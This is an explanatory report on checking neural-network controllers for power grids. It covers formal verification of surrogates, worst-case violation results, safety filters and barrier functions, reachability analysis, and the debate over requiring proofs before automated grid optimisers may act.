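Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. For some neural networks, engineers can also prove that no input in a given range leads to a command that breaks a stated limit. Computer scientists call this verification. It matters most for surrogates and learned policies, which, unlike a solver, do not enforce limits each time they run.

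A verification problem consists of a trained network, a range of inputs (for example, every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum) and a limit. A program called a verifier searches for the worst-case violation, the largest breach of the limit that any input in the range can produce. If that is zero, the limit holds throughout the range. Otherwise, an exact verifier also returns the input that causes it, and engineers can confirm the breach by running the network on that input.

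### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network sets the output of a power station from the demand x, scaled so that 0 is the lowest demand in the range and 1 the highest:

output = 60 + 50 × max(0, x − 0.5) − 30 × max(0, x − 0.8) MW

The station's limit is 80 MW. Each max(0, ·) is a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A real network has hundreds of these units in layers, each feeding the next.

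The quickest check tracks the range of possible values through the network. The first unit lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the output cannot exceed 60 + 50 × 0.5 − 30 × 0 = 85 MW. This bound is above the limit, so the check cannot certify the network, but it does not show a violation either. The bound combines the first unit's value at x = 1 with a value of 0 for the second unit, which occurs only when x is 0.8 or less.

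The second unit switches on at x = 0.8, so the ranges below and above that point can be checked separately. Below 0.8 the second unit is zero, and the output is at most 60 + 50 × 0.3 = 75 MW. Above 0.8 both units are on, and the formula simplifies to 59 + 20x, which is at most 79 MW. The network is therefore safe for every x from 0 to 1.

### Exact answers and fast ones

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced verification to power systems by rewriting the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch b that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input z always lies between l and u, its output h must satisfy

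h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × b, h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

These conditions force h to be zero when b is 0 and to equal z when b is 1. The rewriting is exact. In the example, a solver that maximises the output over x and both switches returns 79 MW at x = 1.

A network with 150 units has about 10⁴⁵ possible switch settings, compared with four for two switches. Solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) note in *E-Globe* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Simplifying the network helps. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained a network with 150 units to label the operating points of a 9-node grid as safe or unsafe. When they set 80% of its weights to zero and retrained it, the average solving time fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds, while accuracy on test data fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%.

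Faster verifiers replace each unit with straight lines that lie above and below it, then pass these lines from layer to layer. Unlike plain ranges, the lines keep track of x, so its effects on different units can cancel. In the example, the first unit never exceeds 0.5x, and the second is never less than k × (x − 0.8) for any k between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most

60 + 25x − 30k × (x − 0.8)

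With k = 0, the bound is 85 MW again. With k = 5/6, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 80 MW for every x, which just meets the limit but leaves no room for rounding error. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts with lines that are quick to compute, adjusts their slopes in this way, and splits the problem only where the result is still unclear.

*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) compared a GPU-accelerated verifier with a general-purpose solver on a 1,000-unit neural network that sets generators on a 300-node grid. The researchers added layers to the network that calculate the smallest remaining margin among all 68 generator limits, so one check covered them all. These layers use the identity min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), and the verifier can treat max(0, a − b) as one more unit.

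When every load could vary by 25% up or down, the neural network could violate the real generator limits. It passed only when the researchers raised those limits by 20%. α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds to prove that the network stayed within the raised limits, while the general-purpose solver had not finished after an hour.

### What the first worst cases looked like

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to calculate how badly a grid surrogate could break its limits. Their networks imitated the simplified DC optimal power flow on grids of 9 to 300 nodes. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they drew 100,000 samples from this range for training and testing, recorded the largest violation in any of them, and then solved for the true worst case. These are averages over five networks per grid:

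| Grid | Generator limits: worst sample | Generator limits: true worst case | Line limits: worst sample | Line limits: true worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 nodes | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 nodes | 149 MW | 998 MW | 15.6 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 nodes | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

The paper's abstract puts the gap at up to a factor of ten, but the detailed results include a factor of nearly 33 for lines on the 118-node grid. On average, the true worst case was 6.7 times the worst sample. The 57-node result, by contrast, proves that no combination of loads in the range could make those networks overload a line.

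The worst cases lay at the edge of the input range, which helps explain why so many samples missed them. If a violation requires ten independent loads to be in the top 5% of their ranges at once, a random sample has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of meeting that condition. In about half of the calculations, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, which makes up any difference between the network's total and actual demand. Small errors at many other generators can add up there.

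Venzke and colleagues suggest training a network on a wider range than it will be used on, because the errors are concentrated at the edges of the training range. On three of the grids, narrowing the range of use from 60–100% to 68–92% reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

The whole calculation took about five minutes on a laptop. Calculating how far a command could be from the true optimum was harder. It took about 26 minutes on the 118-node grid, and on the two largest grids it had not produced an exact answer after three hours. On the 118-node grid, the largest error in a generator's setting was 2.7 times that generator's operating range.

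These proofs used the DC model, so they did not cover voltage or reactive power. The full AC equations make an exact search much harder, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) call the exact problem intractable in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*. They solved a loosened version and tightened it step by step, which gave upper bounds on the error of neural power-flow models for grids of up to 200 nodes.

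### Training a surrogate against its worst case

A verifier can also help to train the network. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, added the verifier's quick straight-line bounds to the quantity that training minimises. This penalises the largest violation that the bounds cannot rule out anywhere in the load range, whereas an ordinary penalty covers only the training examples. They trained surrogates for grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 nodes, again with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

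Two established neural network designs differ in what can be proved about them. A power network predicts each generator's output and voltage, and a conventional power-flow program then calculates the rest of the grid's state. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every node, and direct formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. A verifier can handle those formulas but not the power-flow program's repeated calculations, so only the voltage network allows proofs about line flows and about voltages away from the generators.

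After training, the researchers used the full verifier to bound each worst-case violation. The verifier can only confirm or reject a proposed limit on the violation, so they narrowed the bound by repeated halving, for up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. The table shows the bounds for ordinary training and training against the worst case. Voltage violations are fractions of nominal voltage. Outputs are calculated assuming that one unit of power in the paper is 100 MW, as is usual for these test grids.

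| Grid | Generator voltage, power network | Any voltage, voltage network | Generator output, power network | Generator output, voltage network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 1.09 → 0.02 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 237 → 131 MW | 6,889 → 73 MW |
| 118 nodes | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 606 → 114 MW | 7,098 → 232 MW |
| 300 nodes | 2.33 → 0.10 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 2,973 → 1,650 MW | 17,185 → 1,720 MW |
| 793 nodes | 2.83 → 0.09 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 3,886 → 411 MW | 382,000 → 466 MW |

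Giraud and colleagues also proved that the retrained voltage network for the 57-node grid predicts no overloaded line anywhere in the range. On the other grids, the bound on line violations fell by a factor of at least seven.

The researchers describe this as the first verification of all operational constraints for large surrogates of this kind. They obtained a bound on violations of every type of limit, but the networks may still exceed those limits. A voltage violation of 0.35 is very large. If the upper limit is 110% of nominal, the bound does not rule out a voltage of 145%.

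Part of the improvement is also in what the verifier can prove. The ordinary network's bounds were extremely loose, since they allowed a violation of 382,000 MW on a grid with a total demand of about 13,000 MW. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found by testing and the verifier's bound. For voltage on the 793-node grid, that is between 0.01 and 53.0 for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the retrained one. The retrained network has a far better guarantee, but its true worst case may not be smaller. Someone who compared the two only on the 5,000 test cases would have chosen the ordinary network.

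Closing that gap requires both a better search for bad inputs and tighter bounds. Li and colleagues built a verifier that improves both until the worst case found nearly matches the proven bound, but they tested it on image classifiers, not grid surrogates.

### What each design costs

The voltage network runs between 6,780 and about 60,400 times as fast as a conventional optimal power flow. The power network runs only 40 to 140 times as fast, because it still has to run a power-flow program. In tests, both produced generation costs within about 4% of the optimum. Training the voltage network for the 793-node grid took 28 hours with the worst-case penalty and 20 hours without it. Training the power network took under two hours, and the penalty added almost nothing to that.

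The voltage network trades physical accuracy for speed and provability. The demand implied by its predicted voltages at each node differs from the demand it was given. On the 793-node grid, the average mismatch at individual loads was about 10% for active power with ordinary training and 15% with the worst-case penalty. For reactive power, it rose from 18% to 28%. Errors at different nodes partly cancel, so the mismatch for the whole grid was only 1% to 3%.

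This weakens the proofs about lines and voltages, because they apply only to the state the network predicts. If an operator sends the generator settings to the power stations, the real voltages and flows will depend on the real demand. Giraud and colleagues calculate that on a line with very low impedance, a 1% error in voltage can produce an error in current of 50 times the base value. The power network does not have this problem, because its power-flow program balances every node, but the evidence about its line flows comes only from tests.

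Giraud and colleagues consider the remaining violations of generator limits less serious, because an operator can cap a command at the generator's limit. But if a cap cuts one station's command by 466 MW, other stations have to supply that power, and the resulting flows are no longer the ones the verifier checked.

### How reliable are the verifiers?

An annual competition tests verifiers on shared problems, including a set built around surrogates for the full optimal power flow. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 power-flow problems, proving the required property in 62 and finding a violation in six (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

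These figures measure how well the verifiers perform, not how safe the surrogates are. In each problem, the verifier must determine whether violations stay below a chosen threshold when the loads vary around one known demand pattern. The designers set the ranges and thresholds so that a simple search would find no violation, which means such a search had missed the six violations.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid input to demonstrate it. α,β-CROWN did so once and settled 3,164 problems correctly. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input, but there is no equally simple test for a verdict of "safe". The organisers have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

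Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds every step, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software or hardware. The bound of exactly 80 MW in the worked example would have this problem. A designer can avoid it by proving a slightly stricter limit than the grid needs.

These methods are far from being able to verify language-model agents. The competition's two image transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, had only two or three layers because their designers made them small enough to verify. It is also unclear how to define the full range of instructions an operator might type.

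### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only inputs within its range. At x = 1.1, 10% beyond the top of the range, the network in the worked example sets 81 MW and breaks its limit. Venzke and colleagues excluded loads above 100% because the optimal power flow often has no solution there without disconnecting customers. This is reasonable for training, but it leaves out the conditions in which an operator would most need the guarantee. A lower limit of 60% can also exclude nights with low demand, when high voltage is a common danger. Software can at least detect an input outside the range and pass the decision to a conventional solver.

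The range can also be too broad. When every load varies independently, the range includes combinations of loads that weather and daily habits make almost impossible, and the worst case may be one of them. Designers can exclude these combinations by adding conditions, but faulty meters can still produce them.

Faulty readings affect some proofs more than others. The proof that the example network never outputs a command above 80 MW holds even if the demand reading is wrong, as long as it is in the range. A proof about line flows also depends on the real demand. With a frozen meter like the one in Germany in 2019, every command could be consistent with the proof while the real flow exceeded the line's limit.

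Proofs about flows also assume a particular network model. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout, so losing a line, or recording its rating wrongly, invalidates their results for line limits. Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) offer a partial remedy in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*. They train a surrogate on the intact grid and represent a lost line as a change in the power entering the grid at the line's two ends. That change depends on the voltages being calculated, so the surrogate repeats its calculation until the answer settles. On a 118-node grid, they certified that the answer would settle for every single-line outage they tested. The answers were accurate in their tests, but the certification does not prove them correct. The method also works only if someone knows which line is out.

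The proofs described so far also cover only steady states, not the changes between them. The example network sets 60 MW at x = 0.5 and 75 MW at x = 0.8. Both are within the limit, but if demand rose suddenly, the power station might be unable to add the extra 15 MW quickly enough. Giraud and colleagues leave limits on the speed of such changes to future work. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply the same verifier to the stability of controllers over time in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

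A proof covers only harms that someone has written down as limits. Worst-case training of the power networks penalised violations of generator limits but not of line limits. On the 300-node grid, the proven bounds for the generators improved, but the largest line violation found in testing rose from 1.20 to 1.77 in the paper's units.

The limits in Giraud and colleagues' study apply to the intact grid and do not include the N-1 rule. Chevalier and colleagues tried an N-1 proof on a grid with only four nodes and four lines. An exact solver showed that the network was safe at all six settings of the line limits, but the fast bounds, without splitting, confirmed this only for the two loosest.

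A limit on each device can also fail to prevent harm that several devices cause together. In the earlier example with 300 MW of batteries, every battery stayed within its own rating, and a verifier would have certified each one.

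## Can a safety filter keep the grid within limits whatever the optimiser asks for?

A safety filter, or shield, is a separate component between the optimiser and the equipment. It checks each command against the present state of the grid, and changes or rejects any that would break a limit. A filter can supervise an optimiser too large to verify, because it checks only the command it has just received, while a neural-network verifier has to cover a whole range of inputs in advance. Unlike constrained training, a filter also keeps working in conditions that the training never covered.

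A filter can guarantee safety only if a safe command always exists and the filter's model and measurements match the real grid, and neither condition is certain to hold.

### Simulating each command first

One design runs every proposed command through a model of the grid. If the optimiser proposes opening a line, the filter calculates the resulting flows and passes the command only if no line would exceed its limit. Also enforcing the N-1 rule takes 60 power-flow calculations per command on a grid with 59 lines. Grid2Op's *Simulator* documentation page includes a short program for this check.

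When a command fails the safety check, the filter can substitute a prepared fallback or search for the nearest command that passes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* calls these methods action replacement and action projection, and reports that projection is more popular in power systems. Replacement needs a rule for recognising unsafe commands and a backup policy, and both are hard to design for a complicated grid.

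### Limiting the speed of approach

A control barrier function measures how far the grid's present state is from a limit. A filter that uses this function restricts how fast that distance may shrink, and the restriction tightens as the grid gets closer to the limit.

Take a 50 Hz grid with 10,000 MVA of machines and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Supply and demand are otherwise balanced, frequency is 49.7 Hz, and the designer has set a floor of 49.5 Hz. The inertia formula gives

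rate of change of frequency = 50 × ΔP ÷ (2 × 4 × 10,000) = ΔP ÷ 1,600

An optimiser that finds power cheap orders a fleet of batteries to charge at 400 MW. Frequency would fall by 0.25 Hz per second and reach the floor in 0.8 seconds. The filter's rule is

permitted fall = 0.5 per second × (frequency − 49.5)

At 49.7 Hz this allows 0.1 Hz per second, so the filter passes 160 MW of the 400 MW. At 49.6 Hz it passes 80 MW, and at 49.5 Hz it passes nothing. The distance to the floor is 0.2 × e^(−0.5t) Hz after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

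The designer chooses the factor of 0.5. With a factor of 0.1 the filter would pass only 32 MW at 49.7 Hz, and with a factor of 2 it would pass the full 400 MW until frequency reached 49.625 Hz. A larger factor makes the filter interfere less with the optimiser but leaves less time to react.

The filter also has to update often enough. If it recalculates every three seconds, it holds the first 160 MW command for that whole time, and frequency falls by 0.3 Hz to 49.4 Hz. With a factor of 0.5, updating at least every two seconds prevents this.

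Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, tested barrier filters on a simulated 60 Hz grid with 39 nodes. Each filter measured frequency and its rate of change at one inverter and adjusted that inverter's power, without communicating with the others. When demand suddenly rose by 525 MW without filters, frequency at several inverters fell below the limit of 0.07 Hz under nominal. With filters, frequency stayed within the limit in both the simplified model used for the design and a detailed waveform model.

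The strict guarantee in that paper applies to an ideal central filter with complete information about the grid. For the local filters, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove that the grid's departure from the ideal behaviour stays within a bound that grows with the filter's response time. In their simulations, filters with a response time of up to about 0.012 seconds kept the grid within the limit. Slower filters did not, and the violations appeared earlier and grew faster in the detailed model than in the simplified one. When the researchers capped the inverters' power, two inverters reached their caps and frequency at one of them fell below the limit.

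### How a simulating filter performed in Grid2Op

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026) tested a filter that simulates the effect of each command one step ahead. The study compared an ordinary learned policy with a two-level one, in which the higher level proposes goals for the network's layout. Both policies were trained on a grid with 14 substations. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours of simulated time. In the outage tests, the grid lost a line at the start of each run.

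| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, 30 runs | Ordinary policy | 164 | 92% | None |
| | Ordinary policy with filter | 188 | 89% | Not reported |
| | Random actions with filter | 102 | 96% | Not reported |
| Line outage, 20 runs | Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | None |
| | Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
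| | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

All the results are averages. The filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival after an outage, which is the clearest evidence in its favour. But peak loading still averaged 114%, although the paper describes safety as an invariant that the filter enforces. The filter can only block actions the policy proposes, and here the outage itself could cause an overload. In normal conditions, random actions with the filter lasted only about half of each run, which suggests that a series of individually approved actions can still lead to failure.

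The two-level policy survived every outage run, but the filter intervened only five times across all 20 runs. The policy's survival was therefore mostly due to its own actions, and the study reports no outage results for the policy without the filter.

The study also tested its controllers on a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining them. Every controller survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a filter, so this test cannot show that the filter prevented a failure. The filter still intervened 12.4 times per run with the two-level policy. It reduced that policy's peak loading from 98% to 87%, but the ordinary policy reached only 88% without a filter.

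The samples are small. As calculated earlier, 20 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The paper does not state how many runs it used for the comparison on the larger grid, but its default is five, and five clean runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 45%. It also does not report how much the results varied between runs.

The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently. It sets the filter's limit at 100% line loading in one place and 98% in another, and it describes the fallback sometimes as the nearest safe action and sometimes as no action. It gives the larger grid 118 nodes but only 59 lines, which is too few to connect them. It still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. The numbers are best treated as preliminary.

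A low intervention rate does not justify removing the filter. The review of safe reinforcement learning describes training in which each intervention reduces the policy's reward, and suggests that a well-trained policy may then no longer need a filter. Tabas and Zhang's unfiltered policy is evidence against relying on this, because it looked safe by the end of training but was not.

### Enclosing every possible trajectory

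A filter can still fail in a situation that no simulation has covered. Reachability analysis addresses this by calculating a region that contains every path the grid could follow for a given range of starting points and disturbances. If the region never touches a limit, none of those paths can break that limit.

Suppose frequency on the example grid is between 49.69 and 49.71 Hz, and an unknown imbalance of up to 80 MW can change it by up to 0.05 Hz per second in either direction. After one second it must lie between 49.64 and 49.76 Hz, and after three seconds between 49.54 and 49.86 Hz. The analysis therefore proves that frequency stays above 49.5 Hz for three seconds. After four seconds the lower bound is 49.49 Hz, so the analysis can't guarantee that frequency stays above 49.5 Hz for that long.

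On a real grid, thousands of quantities interact, so the analysis encloses the possible states in simple shapes that are somewhat too large. A shape may touch a limit even if the grid cannot break that limit. The shapes also tend to grow with time, as in the example, which makes long periods harder to certify.

*Power System CBFs* combines a barrier filter with reachability analysis and tests it on the four-generator Kundur two-area grid and the ten-generator IEEE 39-bus grid. The filter adjusts the targets of the generators' voltage controllers and governors, which act less directly than the batteries in the 160 MW example. A new governor target moves a valve, which changes the turbine's power, which then changes the generator's speed. The filter therefore has to restrict how quickly the grid's rate of approach to a limit changes, and so on through the chain. This requires three successive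 derivatives for frequency and four or five for voltage.

If no available command satisfies every barrier condition, the filter still returns one, allowing a violation but penalising it heavily. The table shows the paper's safety scores converted into the largest deviation from nominal at any supervised point. The limits were 5% for voltage and 0.5 Hz for frequency.

| Grid and disturbance | Without filter | With filter |
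|---|---|---|
| Kundur, 5% rise in load, voltage filter | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Kundur, 5% rise in load, voltage and frequency filter | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Kundur, loss of a generator | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 39-bus, loss of a generator | 0.25 Hz | 0.09 Hz |
| 39-bus, 15% rise in load | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| 39-bus, 20% rise in load | Voltage collapse | 9.1% |

The filter prevented a collapse in the last test and, in the second, kept the grid within a limit that it broke without the filter. But the filtered grid still broke its limit in three of the six tests. With the 15% rise in load, the filter pushed all ten voltage controllers to the ends of their permitted ranges, but this was not enough to keep the grid within its limit. In the frequency test on the 39-bus grid, the deviation was smaller with the filter, which is odd because the filter issued no commands.

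### What the reachability proofs covered

The formal proofs cover two mild cases, one on each grid, but none of the disturbances in the table. In both cases, load rose by 2% and could differ from the forecast by about 1%. They cover voltage on the Kundur grid for 1.5 seconds and frequency on the 39-bus grid for 2.5 seconds. As a check, the researchers simulated 50 random paths in each case, and all of them stayed inside the calculated region.

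The proofs also don't show that the filter's choices make an unsafe grid safe. Each proof either assumes that the filter does nothing or allows it to issue any command within its permitted range. In the first case, the proof shows that the grid is safe without the filter. In the second, it shows that the grid is safe whichever of those commands the filter issues.

The researchers had to narrow the range of disturbances because their original bounds allowed load to rise to about 4,000 times its normal level. A forecast range is far more realistic, but it leaves out events that nobody forecast.

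The theory also assumes that the grid's equations are smooth. It excludes hard limiters, which cap a signal such as the current that magnetises a generator, deadbands, which make a controller ignore small errors, and the logic that stops a controller from accumulating error while its output is at a cap. Large disturbances push equipment into these limits, but the study's scenarios deliberately avoid them. The study leaves protection relays for future work, so its proof does not cover a cascade like the Iberian blackout.

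The researchers handled the loss of a generator by switching to a second model the moment it happened. A real filter would have to detect the loss first. On the 39-bus grid, the filter supervised voltage at only seven nodes, because each node needs a local generator for the filter to act on and a starting voltage within limits.

Computing time is a further obstacle. The filter had 20 milliseconds per step. In the hardest voltage test it averaged 15 milliseconds but sometimes took 87, and equipment would have to keep following an old command until it finished. The reachability analysis took about eight minutes to cover 2.5 seconds on the 39-bus grid, which is acceptable for work done in advance but too slow for an emergency. Preparing the filter's equations for a 140-bus grid did not finish in a practical time.

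### Traps and states with no safe command

A command can pass a one-step check and still lead to a state from which every option is bad. In the earlier example of a town with a 100 MW line, suppose demand is 95 MW and rises by 2 MW every five minutes. A local station is producing 20 MW, and the optimiser commands a shutdown to save money. A one-step filter calculates that the line will carry 97 MW at the next step and allows the command. After 15 minutes the line has to carry 101 MW, and because the station needs an hour to restart, the only way to keep the line within its limit is to disconnect customers.

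A barrier filter can also leave the grid unable to stay within limits after a fault. In the 160 MW example, the filter lets charging lower the frequency from 49.7 to 49.6 Hz in about 1.4 seconds. Suppose a 400 MW power station then trips. The batteries can discharge at up to 300 MW, and other reserves cover the remaining 100 MW gradually over four seconds. Frequency falls by another 0.125 Hz to 49.475 Hz, below the floor. If the station had tripped at 49.7 Hz, frequency would have stopped falling at 49.575 Hz. The filter worked as specified throughout, but its rule did not include the N-1 requirement.

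The underlying theorem does not cover such states. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) states explicitly that there must always be at least one admissible command. For a single barrier condition, *Power System CBFs* tests this by checking the most helpful command the equipment can deliver. If that command fails, no safe one exists. The test fails after the trip at 49.6 Hz, because the filter permits a fall of 0.05 Hz per second, but frequency falls at 0.0625 Hz per second even with the batteries at full discharge.

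A safety filter can keep the system out of many states it couldn't safely recover from by allowing a command only if a way to recover would remain afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods that do this, mainly with examples from robotics. Each needs a backup policy and a set of states in which that policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the optimiser's command for one step and the backup policy after that. It accepts the command only if the whole path stays within limits and ends in that set of states.

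In the town example, the backup policy would restart the local station. The simulation would show the line overloading before the restart finished, so the filter would reject the shutdown. This kind of filter keeps a way back to safety available at every step, even when equipment has limited power. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains this for the barrier version.

If the backup policy is poor, the filter rejects harmless commands because it checks what the backup would do next, not what the optimiser would do. A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by searching for the latest moment at which switching to the backup still works. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the optimiser act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. Both methods still depend on the simulated model, and an unexpected outage can make the backup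 fail after the filter has approved a command.

Some grid states may have no safe action for a filter to choose. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates the loss of a line after each of its ten best candidate actions. It leaves one line out of this check because earlier work found that losing it always starts a cascade within three steps. Leaving it out is reasonable when choosing between actions, since none of them prevents the cascade, but the grid remains unprotected against that loss. Only a change made beforehand, such as reducing flows or building a new line, could protect it.

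### When the fallback does harm

Doing nothing is a common fallback when a filter rejects a command, but it is often a poor one. Suppose an outage leaves a line at 114% of its limit and the policy proposes a change that would reduce it to 103%. A filter that rejects every command with a predicted overload will reject this one. If it then does nothing, the line stays at 114% until it disconnects. This behaviour may account for some of the 23.6 interventions per run in the Grid2Op study. The controller in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* avoids the problem by choosing the candidate with the lowest line loading on the intact grid when every candidate fails the N-1 check.

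The list of actions can also be too short. In the Grid2Op study's appendix, the policy could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. After an outage, the filter may therefore have had no good action to approve, although changing generation might have helped.

A fallback that protects one device can endanger the grid, as the plants' protection relays did in the Iberian blackout. Suppose 300 MW of batteries on the example grid are discharging to cover a shortage, and each battery's safety filter stops it discharging if it loses its frequency reading. A communication fault that affected them all would bring the whole shortage back at once, and frequency would fall by 0.19 Hz per second.

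Several filters can together break a limit without any fault. In the barrier example, if five battery fleets each request 400 MW and each filter accounts only for its own fleet, each filter passes 160 MW, for a total of 800 MW. Frequency then reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds unless the filters update before then. The open questions listed in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) include compatible rules for neighbouring filters, limited power and energy, and stability when filters interact with different devices.

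### When the filter has the same wrong model

A barrier filter tolerates some errors because it measures frequency again at every update. If the example grid's real inertia constant is 2 seconds instead of 4, the 160 MW command lowers frequency twice as fast as the filter calculated. The filter detects this at the next reading and cuts the command sooner. But it has to update at least every second instead of every two. A filter that updates every 1.5 seconds, which would be safe with the 4-second constant, would let frequency fall to 49.4 Hz.

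An unmodelled shortage is worse. Suppose the filter's model treats the rest of the grid as balanced when it is 100 MW short. The filter stops all charging at 49.5 Hz, but frequency keeps falling at 0.0625 Hz per second. A filter that can only limit charging can do nothing more, but if the same rule can also order the batteries to discharge when frequency is below the floor, the fall stops at 49.375 Hz.

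Measuring the rate of change directly, as Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese do, detects the shortage without a model of it but amplifies noise. If two readings 0.02 seconds apart are wrong by 0.001 Hz in opposite directions, the calculated rate is wrong by 0.1 Hz per second, which is the fastest fall the filter permits at 49.7 Hz. Smoothing the readings reduces the noise but adds delay. A meter that always reads 0.05 Hz too high simply lowers the real floor to 49.45 Hz.

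A filter that simulates each command is more vulnerable to errors in its grid model, because it relies on that model to predict the result. If it shares the optimiser's database, a wrong line record can hide an overload from both, and the filter will approve the command that causes it.

The simulation may also leave out parts of the problem. Grid2Op's Simulator class omits the waiting time before a policy may use the same switch again, the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines and the opponent's attacks. Its batteries also never run down, so a filter that used it to check a long plan could approve one that relies on a battery that would actually be empty. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes other tools that simulate future steps from forecasts, but warns that poor forecasts make the results useless.

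The optimiser will often choose a command that only just passes the filter, as it would with any other limit. Suppose the filter allows predicted line loadings up to 98%, and its predictions have a typical error of 3 percentage points. A command with a predicted loading of 98% then has about a one in four chance of overloading the line.

The same Grid2Op page suggests stress-testing each command, such as by raising demand and generation in steps of about 1% up to 10% and choosing the action that copes with the largest increase. This provides a margin if the forecast is too low, but does not help if the line record is wrong.

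## What evidence should be required before an optimiser may act on its own?

Every way of checking an optimiser misses some failures, so whoever connects one to the grid has to decide how much evidence is enough. Some researchers want a mathematical proof, checked by separate software, before the optimiser acts at all. US national laboratories mostly favour giving it authority in stages, supervised by human operators.

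### The case for requiring a proof

David Dalrymple made the case for proof in June 2025, while leading Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives three reasons why testing is not enough for a grid. First, tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. A controller might pass many tests of equipment failure and still fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Second, when a test finds a fault, engineers tend to patch only that case, and the patch can cause another failure. For example, a rule against shutting down a power station when demand is high could block an emergency shutdown. Third, tests cannot prove how a system will behave under all conditions.

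Dalrymple proposes that engineers write the safety requirements as equations and that an AI produce a proof that the controller will meet them. A separate program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller. Operators would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the proof's assumptions.

The first reason has strong support. On one test grid, the true worst overload was nearly 33 times the worst found in 100,000 samples. The second is weaker, because engineers can rerun every old test after each patch, and a specification may need patches too. The third is correct in that tests cannot give certainty, but they can show that the failure rate is probably below a given limit. Dalrymple cites nuclear power, where the standard is often less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Testing to that standard would take about 30,000 simulated years without a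 failure. At the speed the L2RPN organisers allowed, 100 computers could simulate those years in about two weeks. Making the simulator resemble the grid is harder. A proof also depends on a model, but it covers every combination of conditions in that model, however rare.

Engineers object that a proof is only as good as its model and specification. Dalrymple accepts that the guarantee holds only while the real grid is consistent with the model. The specification can also omit a hazard. One of the article's sample requirements is "never let voltage drop below X level", but in the Iberian blackout, with which the article opens, voltage was too high. A controller proved to meet only that requirement could have contributed to the collapse without violating it. The requirement was only an illustration, but Spain's emergency schemes had a similar gap.

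### What has become of Safeguarded AI?

ARIA has since moved the programme's focus away from physical systems such as grids. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine-learning methods. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the necessary capabilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

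Existing application projects will run to their scheduled end. One ARIA-funded project, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Great Britain using many learned policies. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding* (2025), industry has not adopted such methods because they lack safety guarantees.

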